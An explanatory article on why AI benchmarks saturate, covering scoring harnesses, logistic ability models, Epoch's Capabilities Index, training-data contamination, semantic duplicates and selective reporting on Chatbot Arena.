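# Why AI benchmarks saturate, and why general intelligence is hard to measure beyond tasks with known answers

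## What a benchmark measures and what saturation means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. For language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks are mostly exam questions, programming jobs and mathematics problems. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and regulators use them to judge how capable it is. Over the past decade and a half, the best systems have repeatedly done badly on a new test at first, but some years later (lately, one or two) the best systems get almost everything right, and their scores no longer distinguish them. Researchers call this saturation, and they disagree about what it is evidence of.

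### From a question to a score

GPQA Diamond is a typical benchmark, with 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists wrote the questions, which are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Each question is called an *item*. Its author marked one of the four options as correct, and that option is the *ground truth*, the answer that counts as right even if others disagree.

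To test a model on a multiple-choice chemistry question, a program called the *harness* puts the question and its options into a prompt, adds an instruction on how to format the reply, and sends it to the model. The model writes out some reasoning and finishes with a line such as "Answer: C". Another program, the *verifier*, reads the letter from that line and compares it with the answer key, giving one point for a match and zero otherwise. The harness repeats this for every question and averages the points, so a model with 190 correct answers out of 198 scores 96.0%.

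The verifier in this procedure does not check the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the full point, while a correct chemistry answer in the wrong format earns none. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, gives no credit on GPQA Diamond when a reply lacks the required answer line, so some models score below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Epoch AI stores the prompt, reply and mark for each item so that readers can catch such cases.

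A model's score can depend as much on the harness, which sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts, as on the questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Scores also vary by chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an account of tests on very hard mathematics problems, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight problems, or 17%, at least once across the two runs, a measure called pass@2.

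Adamczewski and Bloom argue for a fixed procedure in *FrontierMath Erdős* because the successes AI companies regularly announce are "a numerator without a denominator". Outsiders don't know how many problems the company tried, at what cost, or with how much human help. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Every model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. In looser attempts with bigger budgets, Astra solved three more, which Epoch left out of the score because no other model had the same chances.

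Most benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the score of a group of people on the same items. For GPQA, the leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists about 65% for specialists with doctorates answering in their own field and 34% for experts from other fields. The meaning of "human level" therefore depends heavily on which people took the test.

A benchmark score is the share of its particular items that a model, run in a particular harness, answered in a form the verifier accepts. Concluding that "this model reasons well about science" requires a further argument that success on the items depends on scientific reasoning and little else. Measurement specialists call this *construct validity*, and even a perfect score does not establish it on its own.

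### When a benchmark is saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the differences between the top models are too small to distinguish from noise and their scores are close to the highest that anyone can expect on the test.

GPQA Diamond meets both conditions. On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, dated 1 September 2026, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. First and third place are 0.75 percentage points apart, or one and a half questions out of 198. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each item correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of a chance deviation) is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 198), or about 1.5 points, which is larger than that gap. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its own GPQA scores at around 2 to 3%. The ranking at the top is therefore close to random. Vals AI has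 moved the test to its archive, and the AI developer Anthropic also considers it saturated, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Saturation differs from reaching human level, because models can pass the human baseline long before they run out of room to improve on the test. A model that scores 75% on GPQA and one that scores 90% both beat the specialists' 65%, but the test still easily separates the two models. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because people measure those baselines inconsistently or not at all.

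Top models can also tie far below the maximum score, which the same researchers call *stagnation*. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first ARC-AGI test as an example in the slides that accompany the paper. A new kind of model may still spread the scores out again on a stagnant test because there is room to improve. No future model can do this on a saturated test, since there are almost no points left to gain.

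The two can be hard to tell apart in practice because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. Answer keys contain mistakes, so a model can lose points for correct answers. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, and on the index they build from it, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks show high or very high saturation. They acknowledge that a benchmark can also rate as highly saturated when models cluster tightly at 40%. The 29 are best read as tests that no longer separate the leading models, though some may do so again.

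### Why any fixed test runs from floor to ceiling

Suppose that a model has some level of ability *θ* and an item has some difficulty *b*, measured on the same scale. A standard model in psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, makes the chance of success a logistic function of the difference:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by *e*, about 2.7. The chance is about 5% when ability is three units below the item's difficulty and about 95% when it is three units above. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

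How much ability does it take to cross the steep part? A 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1, which requires θ − b = ln 9, or about 2.2. A 10% chance lies the same distance below. On a test whose items all have the same difficulty, the score therefore climbs from 10% to 90% over about 4.4 units of ability, and outside that band it hardly moves. A test designer can widen the band by mixing easy and hard items. If half the items are 4 units harder than the other half, the climb takes about 6.8 units. But the items stay as they are, and if the ability of the models keeps rising, the score must end up near the top. This happens to well-made tests as well as bad ones. (On four-option questions the floor is about 25%, so the curve needs a correction for guessing, and the upper half keeps its shape.)

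An item also gives little information about ability at the flat ends of the curve. In this model, the information is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 for an item that a system solves half the time and 0.0196 for one that it solves 98% of the time. The easier item gives about 13 times less information, so 198 such items measure a system's ability about as precisely as 16 items that it solves half the time. The formula is symmetric, so a test on which every system scores 2% is as uninformative as one on which every system scores 98%, but it will become more informative as systems improve.

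In the formula, "ability" stands for whatever raises the chance of success on these items. That could be better reasoning, long practice on similar questions, or memory of the answers from training data. Any of these can push a score up the same S-shaped curve.

### How long benchmarks have lasted

The table gives scores for six well-known tests, from launch to a later high point. In ImageNet, a model must name the main object in a photograph. The ImageNet figures are from the winning entries in a yearly contest that allowed five guesses per picture. SuperGLUE is a set of reading and language exercises. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam has questions that specialists wrote to be at the edge of academic knowledge. The later scores for the last three tests come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release page for the model of that name.

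| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Later top score |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 72% (2010) | 98% (2017) |
| SuperGLUE | 71 out of 100 (May 2019) | 91 out of 100 (October 2022) |
| MMLU | 44%, GPT-3 (September 2020) | 92%, OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | 39%, GPT-4 (November 2023) | 96.0%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | under 10% (January 2025) | 65.0% with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) |
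| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

Humanity's Last Exam is the exception. Its two scores are not quite comparable, since the models had no tools at launch, and 65% is far below 100%. Still, three Claude models score between 63.6% and 65.0% in OpenAI's table, and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%. That might be the start of stagnation, or faulty answer keys might have put the highest achievable score well below 100%. We can't tell which from the scores alone. By November, Artificial Analysis was comparing models on a version called HLE-Diamond, with Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

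FrontierMath Tier 4 went from near-zero scores to saturation fastest. Epoch AI published the original FrontierMath in November 2024, with 300 unpublished problems in three tiers of difficulty, and the leading models solved less than 2% of them. When models improved, Epoch added Tier 4, which was harder. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes how mathematicians made it. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field, then turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. At launch, all models together had solved three of the 50 problems, partly by relying on correct assumptions that they had not justified. Epoch wrote that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades.

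This tier of FrontierMath took fourteen months to saturate. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports scores of 13% for GPT-5 Pro and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI then noticed more errors in the problems than it had expected, and Epoch ran an audit in which two AI models flagged suspect problems and mathematicians checked each one. The revised version of June 2026 corrected 12 problems and dropped 7, leaving 43. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, so Astra missed about one problem. Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

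If we use the logistic curve and treat all the problems as if they were equally hard, the rise from 38% to 83% corresponds to 2.1 units of ability. So does the rise from 83% to 97.6%, although it is only a third as large in percentage points. By this estimate, progress held steady while the raw score made it look slower. The estimate is rough, because the audit took place during the first rise and probably accounts for part of it, and because a single problem near the ceiling changes the result a great deal. For Claude Fable 5, 量子位 reports a score of 90.2% and OpenAI reports 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

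OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch used in its earlier runs, along with their solutions, which raises a concern about the result. If that access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch kept back. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. The samples are small, but they show no sign of a leak at that stage. A correct final answer also doesn't show how a model reached it, and the answer key gives the same mark for any method. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution came close to his own.

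In the same month that Astra reached the top of Tier 4, it scored 3% on the Erdős problems. Both results are consistent with a single level of ability, because the two sets of problems differ in difficulty. People disagree about what that ability is. Some think it is general capability, and that tests saturate because the systems are getting better at all kinds of intellectual work. Others attribute much of the rise in scores to fitting the test. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) discusses the principle behind this, Goodhart's law, which is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. A third group accepts that the progress is real but thinks it is largely confined to tasks whose results a program can check, because developers can train a model directly on those. And some researchers define intelligence as efficiency in learning new things. In their view,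 a high score shows skill, which may have taken enormous amounts of data and computing to acquire, but doesn't establish how intelligent the system is.

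## The view that saturation records general progress

The simplest explanation for so many saturated tests is that AI models have become generally more capable. A model that knows more and reasons better will do better on both chemistry questions and programming tasks. Researchers can check part of this view by comparing scores across tests. If one general ability explains the scores, a model that beats another on one test should usually beat it on the rest, and its results on some tests should predict its results on others.

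Psychologists found this pattern in people more than a century ago: those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain it with a *latent* ability, which they can't observe directly but can estimate from the scores it influences. Epoch AI applies the same idea to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it compares to an IQ test.

### Joining many tests into one scale

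The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve from the previous section, now applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single item. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in capability takes models from failing most of the test to passing most of it.

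Suppose two tests have a slope of 1, with difficulty 0 for test A and 3 for test B. Model X has taken only test A and scored 73%, which puts its ability at 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. Model Y has taken only test B and scored 50%, so its ability is 3. The models have no test in common, but the formula still allows a comparison. Y should score σ(3), about 95%, on test A, and X should score σ(1 − 3), about 12%, on test B.

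To know that test B has difficulty 3, we need a model that has taken both tests. Suppose model Z scores 88% on A and 27% on B. The score on A puts Z's ability at 2, and the score on B puts it one unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 3. Chains of such links can connect two tests even if no model has taken both. Once test A saturates, test B still separates the models, so we can keep measuring ability on the same scale.

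Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning.

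The ECI uses the same formula, with units that give Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. It combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch keeps adding results. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch deliberately keeps old, saturated tests in the index so that the scale reaches back to early models. The next table covers three mathematics tests and shows how the harder ones take over as the easier ones saturate. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and the lower tiers of FrontierMath go up to research level. The figures come from the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, which uses an earlier fit of the index. A dash means that the data has no score.

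| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B (July 2023) | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning (February 2025) | 139 | – | 58% | 3% |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

The scale is least reliable for new, hard tests. When almost every model scores near zero, all the data lie on the flat part of the curve, so the fit cannot determine how hard the test is. Ho and colleagues suspected that their method therefore overstated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hard tests in their data, saturated nine months after they published.

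### How much one number explains

The formula accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures make the formula look somewhat better than it is, because the same scores were used to estimate the capabilities.

A better test is whether the number predicts something outside the data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems working on their own, estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models with a known horizon, and checked it on the rest. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). Most single benchmarks did worse. The median R² among the 18 with enough data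 was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and high correlations can easily arise by chance with so few points.

This is good evidence that the tests measure a common ability, and that this ability also helps models with longer tasks. It does not show how far the ability extends, since Epoch itself counts METR's measure among those that focus on programming and mathematics.

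### The index in 2026

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining 0.55 units of capability a year, or about 13 points on the ECI. At that rate, the top score would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 164 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put it at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, close to the extrapolation. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 then reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is clearly above the trend. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) places Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index.

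Epoch also publishes separate values for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the method, which keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the tests in one field. A mathematics value of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as we would expect from a model with a general value of 170. In September, GPT-6 Astra had a record mathematics value of 170 but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. At 13 points a year, Astra's six-point gap between the two fields equals between five and six months of progress.

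The November newsletter lists GPT-6 Astra at 169, three points higher than Lee's September figure. A model's value can change like this even if the model and its scores stay the same, because Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together and refits them all when new results arrive. In the toy case, suppose more models take both tests, and their scores raise the estimated difficulty of test B from 3 to 3.5. Model Y's score on test B is still 50%, but its estimated ability is now 3.5.

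Changing the method can also shift the index's values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a new way of fitting the index that gives better-founded estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identifies a weakness in the new version. A logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so no finite ability corresponds to a perfect score. One remedy is to clip the score to a slightly lower value, but the choice of value can greatly change the estimated ability. On a test with difficulty 0 and slope 1, a score of 99% implies an ability of 4.6, and 99.9% implies 6.9. Perfect scores become more common as tests saturate, so an index that outlasts its benchmarks still needs new, harder ones.

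Anyone using the index should compare values from the same fit. For example, Fable 5.2's value of 174 is eight points above Astra's September value but only five above Astra's November value.

### Whether progress has sped up

If a general ability drives the scores, a better way of building models should raise many measures at once. *Reasoning models*, which arrived in 2024 and write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, are the obvious case to examine.

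Ho and colleagues looked for a bend in the capability trend and found one in April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models. The best models gained 0.35 units per year before that date and 0.69 per year after it, a 1.95-fold acceleration. The bend is weak evidence on its own, because the acceleration fell just short of the twofold threshold they had set for a detection. Their method also falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when they tested it on artificial data that contained none.

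Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) studies four measures more carefully: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, and repeated the process with later cut-offs. A curve with many bends can fit the earlier data closely and still predict the later data badly.

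On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards fit about as well on individual measures, so the exact rate is uncertain, but a single straight line from 2023 onwards did not fit.

WeirdML was the exception, with steady progress throughout. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that laboratories have not trained models for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect.

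Epoch warns that the three measures on which progress sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and where laboratories have concentrated their training. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up at all. WeirdML is also an automatically scored programming test, but progress on it did not speed up, so checkable answers alone do not guarantee faster progress. If Epoch's explanation is right, the speed-up depended on how closely a test resembled the training, which would not be true of a purely general improvement.

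### Problems with no answer to remember

Memorisation may explain part of a high score on an old test, but an open problem has no published solution for a model to memorise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time it was released. Its two proofs in Epoch's Erdős trial are further examples.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models, which are the same model with different safeguards, solved two open problems in black hole physics before their release. They also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language that lets a program check every step. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, but a proof written for mathematicians leaves out many steps, and the models had to supply them.

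These results show that models do more than look up stored answers. A model may well solve an open problem by combining methods from the literature, but human mathematicians do that too, and it takes more than recall.

Sceptics of general progress can reasonably reply that proofs are among the easiest kinds of intellectual work to check. A developer can have a model attempt thousands of theorems and reward it whenever a proof checker accepts the result. The model can also use the checker to discard failed attempts while it works on a new problem. A system could become excellent at proofs this way and remain mediocre at writing a business plan or deciding which theorems are worth proving.

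Defenders of the general view can answer that a proof checker only accepts or rejects a proof, so the model still has to find the idea behind it. That requires planning, connecting distant results and detecting when an approach is failing, and it would be odd if none of these abilities helped with other work. This seems plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from tasks that have no checker.

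### One ability, or many that rise together

Benchmark scores can be correlated without depending on a single ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age. Release date plays a similar role for AI models. A model from 2026 has usually had more computing power and better data than one from 2023, and more training in mathematics, programming and the use of images. If laboratories work on all of these at the same time, the scores will rise together even if improving one skill does not improve any other.

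The difference matters for tasks that no laboratory has trained for, because a model with better general ability should improve on them too, while one with more separately trained skills might not. In its strongest form, the general view implies that all measurable abilities follow one curve, whether or not anyone has trained for them.

Comparing models of about the same age or level is one way to separate the two explanations, because it removes much of the common trend and makes differences between skills easy to see. In Epoch's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning and OpenAI's o1-mini at high effort have nearly the same index value, 136 and 137, but they score 22% and 47% on OTIS Mock AIME. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which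 uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns with principal components analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of scores varies. Ho and colleagues report that two components explained most of the variance. The first was roughly the general capability that the index measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still do better on software than expected from their general value. The mathematics gap may be closing, and is within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

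These gaps of a few points between fields are small beside the 52 points that separate Llama 2-7B from GPT-5, so a single number works well for comparing generations of models but less well for choosing between two current ones. But the second component also gives some support to the explanation from training. Anthropic's models are strong in programming, and Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the company optimises for it. A laboratory's training priorities visibly affect its models' scores, and when all the laboratories train for the same thing, the effect becomes part of the index's measure of general capability.

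The choice of tests has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues note that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight in the fit. A different set of tests can rank the models differently. GPT-6 Astra scored about 57 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November 2026, behind Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, but it had held the record on Epoch's index until Fable 5.2 arrived. A higher overall score can also hide a decline in one area. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of long office assignments but presented its work less well.

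A single scale works less well when it has to include people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent reconstruction, adds human groups, from the average person to committees of experts, and uses four dimensions of ability. Its one-dimensional version leaves out tests that people find easy, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles. The omission makes sense, because a test that is easy for people and hard for models has no single difficulty. The ECI infers how difficult tests are for language models, so a model's place on its scale does not translate directly into a level of human ability.

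*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores models on ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing new long-term memories. Newer models may have a different profile. The result still exposes a gap in the argument from correlation, because most benchmarks start afresh with each question and never require a model to remember last week's work. A latent capability estimated from such benchmarks can rise for years while an ability they leave out stays at zero.

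The index also depends on scores accurately reflecting what models can do. Developers may publish only their flattering results, which Epoch AI counters with its own test runs and independent leaderboards. It is harder to correct for developers who train their models towards the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index can overestimate some models as a result, and sees signs that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively than others. If every developer did it to the same extent, all the scores would rise together, and the fit would count the rise as a gain in general capability.

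## The view that saturation records fitting to the test

Developers can raise a model's score on a benchmark without making the model much better at anything else. Some researchers think this happens so often, by design or by accident, that scores climb faster than the abilities they are meant to measure. If they are right, scores on a saturated test partly reflect how much effort developers put into raising them.

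### Goodhart's law

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it to control something. For benchmarks, the pattern is that better models get higher scores. We can write a score as S = A + F, where A comes from the ability the test should measure and F from everything else that earns points, such as remembered answers, practice with the format, luck and loopholes. As long as nobody is trying to raise S, models differ mostly in A, and the score ranks them well.

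Suppose two laboratories each have a model that scores 60 points. The first spends its budget on better reasoning and adds 5 points of A. The second spends its budget on thousands of exercises that resemble the test and adds 8 points of F. The second model now leads by 68 to 65, although the first reasons better.

Ulurmak and Kurban discuss the four ways a measure can fail that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished. If we choose the model with the highest score, we tend to choose one that was also lucky (*regressional* failure). A link between score and ability that held for weaker models may break down at the top of the scale (*extremal*). Training that raises the score directly may leave the ability unchanged (*causal*), and people who know the scoring rule can exploit it (*adversarial*). Researchers can't tell from a suspicious score which of these is happening, so they have to examine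 each route to a higher score separately.

### Test items in the training data

Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. Test items can therefore end up in the training data, even by accident. This is called *contamination*, and it can make a model's score reflect memory instead of skill.

Developers can look for contamination by comparing their training data with the tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they must infer contamination from a model's behaviour. They can check whether the model assigns unusually high probability to a test's wording, can complete a question from its first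 half, or can supply an answer option that has been hidden. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed hidden options far more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This evidence is indirect, because the other options may follow a pattern that reveals the missing one.

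*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives more direct evidence from four *base models*, which have been trained on general text but not yet trained further to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems in the test, in order and with their solutions. In one programming problem, it reproduced the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

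| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjusted average understates its ability, though, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. Its GSM8K score falls from 91% to 17%, but it can probably solve more than 17% of school word problems without having memorised them. Finding out would require testing it on new problems.

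*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this with an earlier generation of models. The researchers had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. A lower score on the new problems would mean little if they were harder, so the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones.

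Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. An earlier version of the study put the largest drop at 13%, a figure Scale Labs still gives. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it had clearly learned some arithmetic reasoning as well.

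Memorisation was only part of the explanation. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have a larger gap between their scores on the two tests, but the correlation was modest, at 0.36. One of the models with the largest gaps did not assign the text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it on synthetic data about the reasoning steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this data contained information about the correct solutions.

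### Practice on similar problems

A developer can remove every copy of a test from the training data and still leave many problems that need the same solution. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues call these *semantic duplicates* in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026). If a test asks for a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise that sets the same task in different words is a semantic duplicate, because a model that learns to solve one can solve the other.

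The researchers searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3, using a 1% sample of the general text and all of the later, more specialised training sets. They found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from the site CodeForces. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces, and none removed even 1% for MBPP.

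To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose just as much on the half without duplicates in the training data. On another detective-story test, the score stayed at about 28%. They call this *shallow generalisation* because the model improved at MuSR problems in general but not at related ones.

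The evidence that the gain is "shallow" is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The detective-story test, on which random guessing would score about 24%, may have been too hard to show an improvement. Duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%. The gain within MuSR persisted in a more realistic trial, with four duplicates of each duplicated item per 10,000 training examples. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained on clean data.

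Zhang and colleagues made the problems in GSM1k as similar as possible to those in GSM8K, which is the right way to detect memorised answers. But a model trained on thousands of similar problems will do well on both sets, so comparing its scores won't reveal this kind of fitting. To detect it, we need a test of the same ability in a different form.

One could object that people also learn by practising, and that a model trained on every common kind of task would be useful however narrowly it generalised. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this objection. It supports the claim that the model is useful, but not the usual interpretation of its score, since someone who sees 87% on a reasoning test will expect the model to reason well about other things.

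### Choosing the best of many versions

Scores can also rise without any training, if a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Singh and colleagues studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Each model *i* has a strength π_i, which the site estimates from the votes by assuming that

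P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

and then converts to a score. Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and withhold the results they did not want. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in 2025.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all equally good, because every measured score contains some luck. If the scores of equally good versions vary around the true value with standard deviation σ, the best score will be too high on average by about 0.56σ with two versions, 1.5σ with ten, and 2σ with 27.

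Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 20 points. If that is a 95% interval, the standard deviation σ is about 10, and a company could expect to gain about 20 points by submitting 27 identical copies and keeping the highest score. Real versions also differ in quality, which increases the gain. Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulations conflict, showing a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, so the experiments on the site are the better guide to the size of the effect.

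Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with data from the site making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts from the same site, these versions beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, according to an AI model that graded the answers. Their scores on the MMLU exam were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

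Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the site. But a flat MMLU score alone does not show that the gains are worthless, because answering exam questions and writing replies that people like are different skills. Several of the researchers also work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site. Neither point affects the experiment with identical copies, where the difference in score cannot have come from a difference in quality.

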